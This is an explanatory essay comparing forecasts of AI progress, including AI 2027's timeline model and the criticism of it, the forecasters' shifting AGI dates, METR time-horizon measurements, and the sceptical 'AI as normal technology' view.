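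In April 2026, the authors estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, they raised the estimate to 70 to 90%. They thought their chapter on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well, but that their chapter on mid-2026 had not, because China had not merged its AI projects as they had described.

In August, Lifland and colleagues thought AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario. In November, they estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Much of the change came from METR's new estimate, so the five-month lead is no more certain than that estimate.

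### The criticism of its timeline model

The team behind the scenario also published a model that forecast when AI could do an AI researcher's coding much faster and more cheaply than people. One version extended METR's 80% horizon, starting from 15 minutes with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gave roughly equal weight to a constant doubling time and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

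A computational physicist who went through the code in mid-2025 made the main technical criticism, which concerned the second curve. On that curve, the time needed for n doublings is

45 · (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Growing from 15 minutes to one working month takes 9.4 doublings, or 28 months. Growing from 15 nanoseconds takes about 45 doublings but only 45 months. An AI with a starting horizon sixty billion times shorter would arrive less than a year and a half later. When a reader ran the whole simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

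The critic also objected that the modellers had fixed the 10% figure without any margin of error and had little evidence for it. One of their arguments, that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, actually supported the opposite conclusion. Shrinking delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies, which is a reason to expect slower growth. Lifland agreed to remove the argument. The modellers defended publishing an imperfect model by saying that it let others see and criticise their reasoning.

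Lifland had never fully trusted the model. Its two versions gave median arrival dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, while Lifland's own median was 2030. The criticism showed that the model gave little support to its early dates, but could not show that they were wrong.

### How the authors' dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates Kokotajlo and Lifland gave over the years for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table also includes the shift of about a year and a half in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

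| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland made his large early changes partly because he had underestimated progress on benchmarks. The move to 2033 followed corrections to the timeline model and METR's finding that AI had slowed programmers down. In April 2026 both forecasters moved their dates earlier because METR's new tasks and newly tested models implied faster growth. Kokotajlo cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut it to 4.5.

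The November revision was much larger. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had put the chance of it arriving before 2029 at 50%. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, as defined above, will arrive before 2028.

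METR's estimate was unlikely under the authors' model. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. The authors then kept only the simulation runs that matched this figure, which gave a median of February 2027. If METR's estimate is too high, this method selects runs that are too fast. When the authors also required a speedup of 1.2 times in May, the dates became later.

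They also tried simpler methods. Extending recent growth in AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Extending staff reports of their own speedup gave mid-2028. These results all rely heavily on recent data from Anthropic, so they provide less independent support for 2027 than they seem to.

### GPT-5 and the slowdown that wasn't

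When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many commentators concluded that AI progress was coming to an end. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes New Scientist on the model's "modest gains" and cites the Financial Times, which asked in a headline whether AI was hitting a wall. The New Yorker's *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) called GPT-5 the latest product to suggest that progress on large language models had stalled. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told the magazine that few companies seemed to find the 2025 models much more useful, according to Futurism's *Long Way to The Top*.

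METR measured GPT-5's horizon at 137 minutes. tdko gives o3's horizon at that time as 92 minutes, somewhat below the figure in METR's paper. Doubling every seven months, a horizon of 92 minutes would have grown to about 135 in nearly four months, so GPT-5 was almost exactly on trend.

The disappointment with GPT-5 may have come partly from its name. The horizon doubled nearly five times in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but someone already using o3 saw little more than half a doubling. In *GPT-5*, Mowshowitz quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thought the improvement from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to o3 a year later was bigger than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

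Three months later, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes and again called the result on-trend. The interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes, too wide for a single measurement to settle the argument. The longer record was more informative, and by April 2026 Epoch AI had found acceleration on three of its four measures.

Marcus's remark was about usefulness to companies, so METR's measurement did not refute it. Programmers' gains from Claude Code dipped in the autumn of 2025, then rose again after Opus 4.5. Marcus may have described that autumn fairly well, but anyone who took it as a sign that coding models would stop improving was proved wrong within months.

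### Greenblatt's forecasts

GPT-5 also disappointed people who knew METR's results. Greenblatt, who had thought a much larger jump was possible, lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. For models to do month-long tasks reliably by the start of 2028, the doubling time would have to fall to 96 days, which Greenblatt thought was about 25% likely. METR's latest doubling time is about 110 days, which is closer to 96 than to 170.

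In 2026 Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, raised the estimated chance of full automation by the end of 2028 to just under 30%. The estimate had earlier dropped from 25% to 15%. Good forecasts should move when evidence arrives, so these changes need not be a sign of indecision. If a forecaster's probabilities are sound and start at p, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For a start of 25% that is 0.19, and the squares of Greenblatt's two changes add up to only 0.03.

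The clearest miss was the forecast of how much AI would speed up research. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, but METR judged in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. If Greenblatt meant the speedup caused by AI alone, the better comparison is 1.7 times, which Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's report. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration, the speedup caused by AI was below 1.41 times. METR also said it would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of 1.3 times. Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but it is hard to tell by how much, and METR studied only one company.

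Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone found METR's result surprising. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, made a different kind of sceptical forecast. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compared AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people controlled. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argued that many steps lie between a more capable model and an effect on society. Organisations have to adopt the model, change how they work and deal with the risks, so rapid progress in the laboratory need not bring equally rapid change outside it.

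Their view therefore does not depend on a slowdown in capability, and they told readers that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt it. This also makes their view hard to test. They call their core thesis a very weak claim that many readers find almost tautological, and it includes no date or rate that could turn out to be wrong.

The evidence on programming partly supports these forecasts. Programmers with agents wrote far more code but released only modestly more software, and people did not spend more time on the many new apps. But companies bought the tools very quickly. Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project. A few years of data cannot show whether AI that could do whole jobs would also spread quickly but affect finished work more slowly.

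Narayanan and Kapoor also point to Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, a 2021 essay about the years up to 2026. They call its technical predictions eerily accurate but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one case, but it supports their claim that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its abilities.

They now allow for a larger exception. In September 2025 they wrote that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In July 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) said that it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one from recursive self-improvement. Narayanan still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work.

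By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agreed with many of their opponents that AI capabilities would keep improving quickly. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they saw a growing gap between tasks that software can check and open-ended ones. When they had agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which will test their doubts about automated research more definitively.

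### What each method got wrong

Extending a trend has worked fairly well for coding, but the forecast depends on how much past data the forecaster uses. The table shows the horizons that different amounts of data implied for November 2026.

| Trend extended | Doubling time | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run trend, from o3 | 7 months | 12 hours |
| METR's trend for 2024 models, from o3 | 143 days | 31 hours |
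| Greenblatt's forecast, from GPT-5 | 170 days | 15 hours |
| METR's January 2026 estimate since 2024, from Opus 4.6 | 89 days | More than 100 hours |

METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours. The trend for 2024 models came closest, although METR had little confidence in it. But extrapolating from the latest pace in the same way in early 2026 would have led to a large overestimate. These comparisons are rough because METR changed its tasks. For instance, GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer on the January tasks than on the earlier ones, which would raise the forecast from Greenblatt's pace to about 24 hours.

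Forecasters who model the inputs to AI progress can give reasons for a change of pace, which they can't get from a fitted line. But they have to estimate how inputs turn into progress from past data. Whitfill and colleagues based their dates on the assumption that the past relationship between compute and horizons would hold, but horizons then grew much faster. The AI Futures Project included AI's help with research in its model, which still gave the speedup at Anthropic a very low probability.

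Comparisons with other technologies are more useful for identifying obstacles than for predicting when they will take effect. The history of electricity may help explain why factories take years to reorganise, but a company can start using a coding agent the same day. By contrast, Alexander's rule about how long trends last gives a probability for any date but doesn't account for what might cause a trend to end.

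Experts can weigh evidence that is hard to put into a formula, but recent experience easily sways them. Epoch AI found that forecasters had overestimated progress in 2025. Several then underestimated progress in 2026, as Cotra did in January. Correcting for the 2025 error would therefore have made their 2026 forecasts worse.

People inside AI companies know more, but they also have an interest in how the public sees their products. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave reasons to doubt this. The deadline has not yet passed, but in November METR found that the models still needed people for the most important parts of training.

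### Why the same data give different dates

Some forecasters agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they measure. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and the company Mechanize, whose dates for human-level AI differ largely because they disagree about how closely benchmark scores track progress towards it.

Forecasters who use METR's chart also have to decide what horizon would be long enough. For a superhuman coder, one of the two main modellers behind *AI 2027* chose an 80% horizon of a month and a half, and the other chose ten years. The table shows when each threshold would be reached, starting from an 80% horizon of six hours in November 2026, which is a rough estimate from METR's 50% figure.

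| Threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A month and a half | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| Ten years | Mid-2030 | Late 2033 |

The forecasts' dates differ by five years even though they all start from the same measurement. Greenblatt and Kokotajlo also disagreed in August 2025. Greenblatt thought that once models could reliably do month-long benchmark tasks, they would need about two more years to fully automate research engineering. Kokotajlo expected a shorter gap. He also gave about a 35% chance that the doubling time of horizons would shrink enough for them to grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10 or 15%.

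There is also no agreed rate at which past breakthroughs arrived. Someone who counts reasoning models as the only major advance of the past seven years might expect another about once every seven years. If such advances come at random, that rate implies a 25% chance of at least one in the next two years. Counting three major advances over the same period raises the chance to 58%, and METR's smooth trend is consistent with either count.
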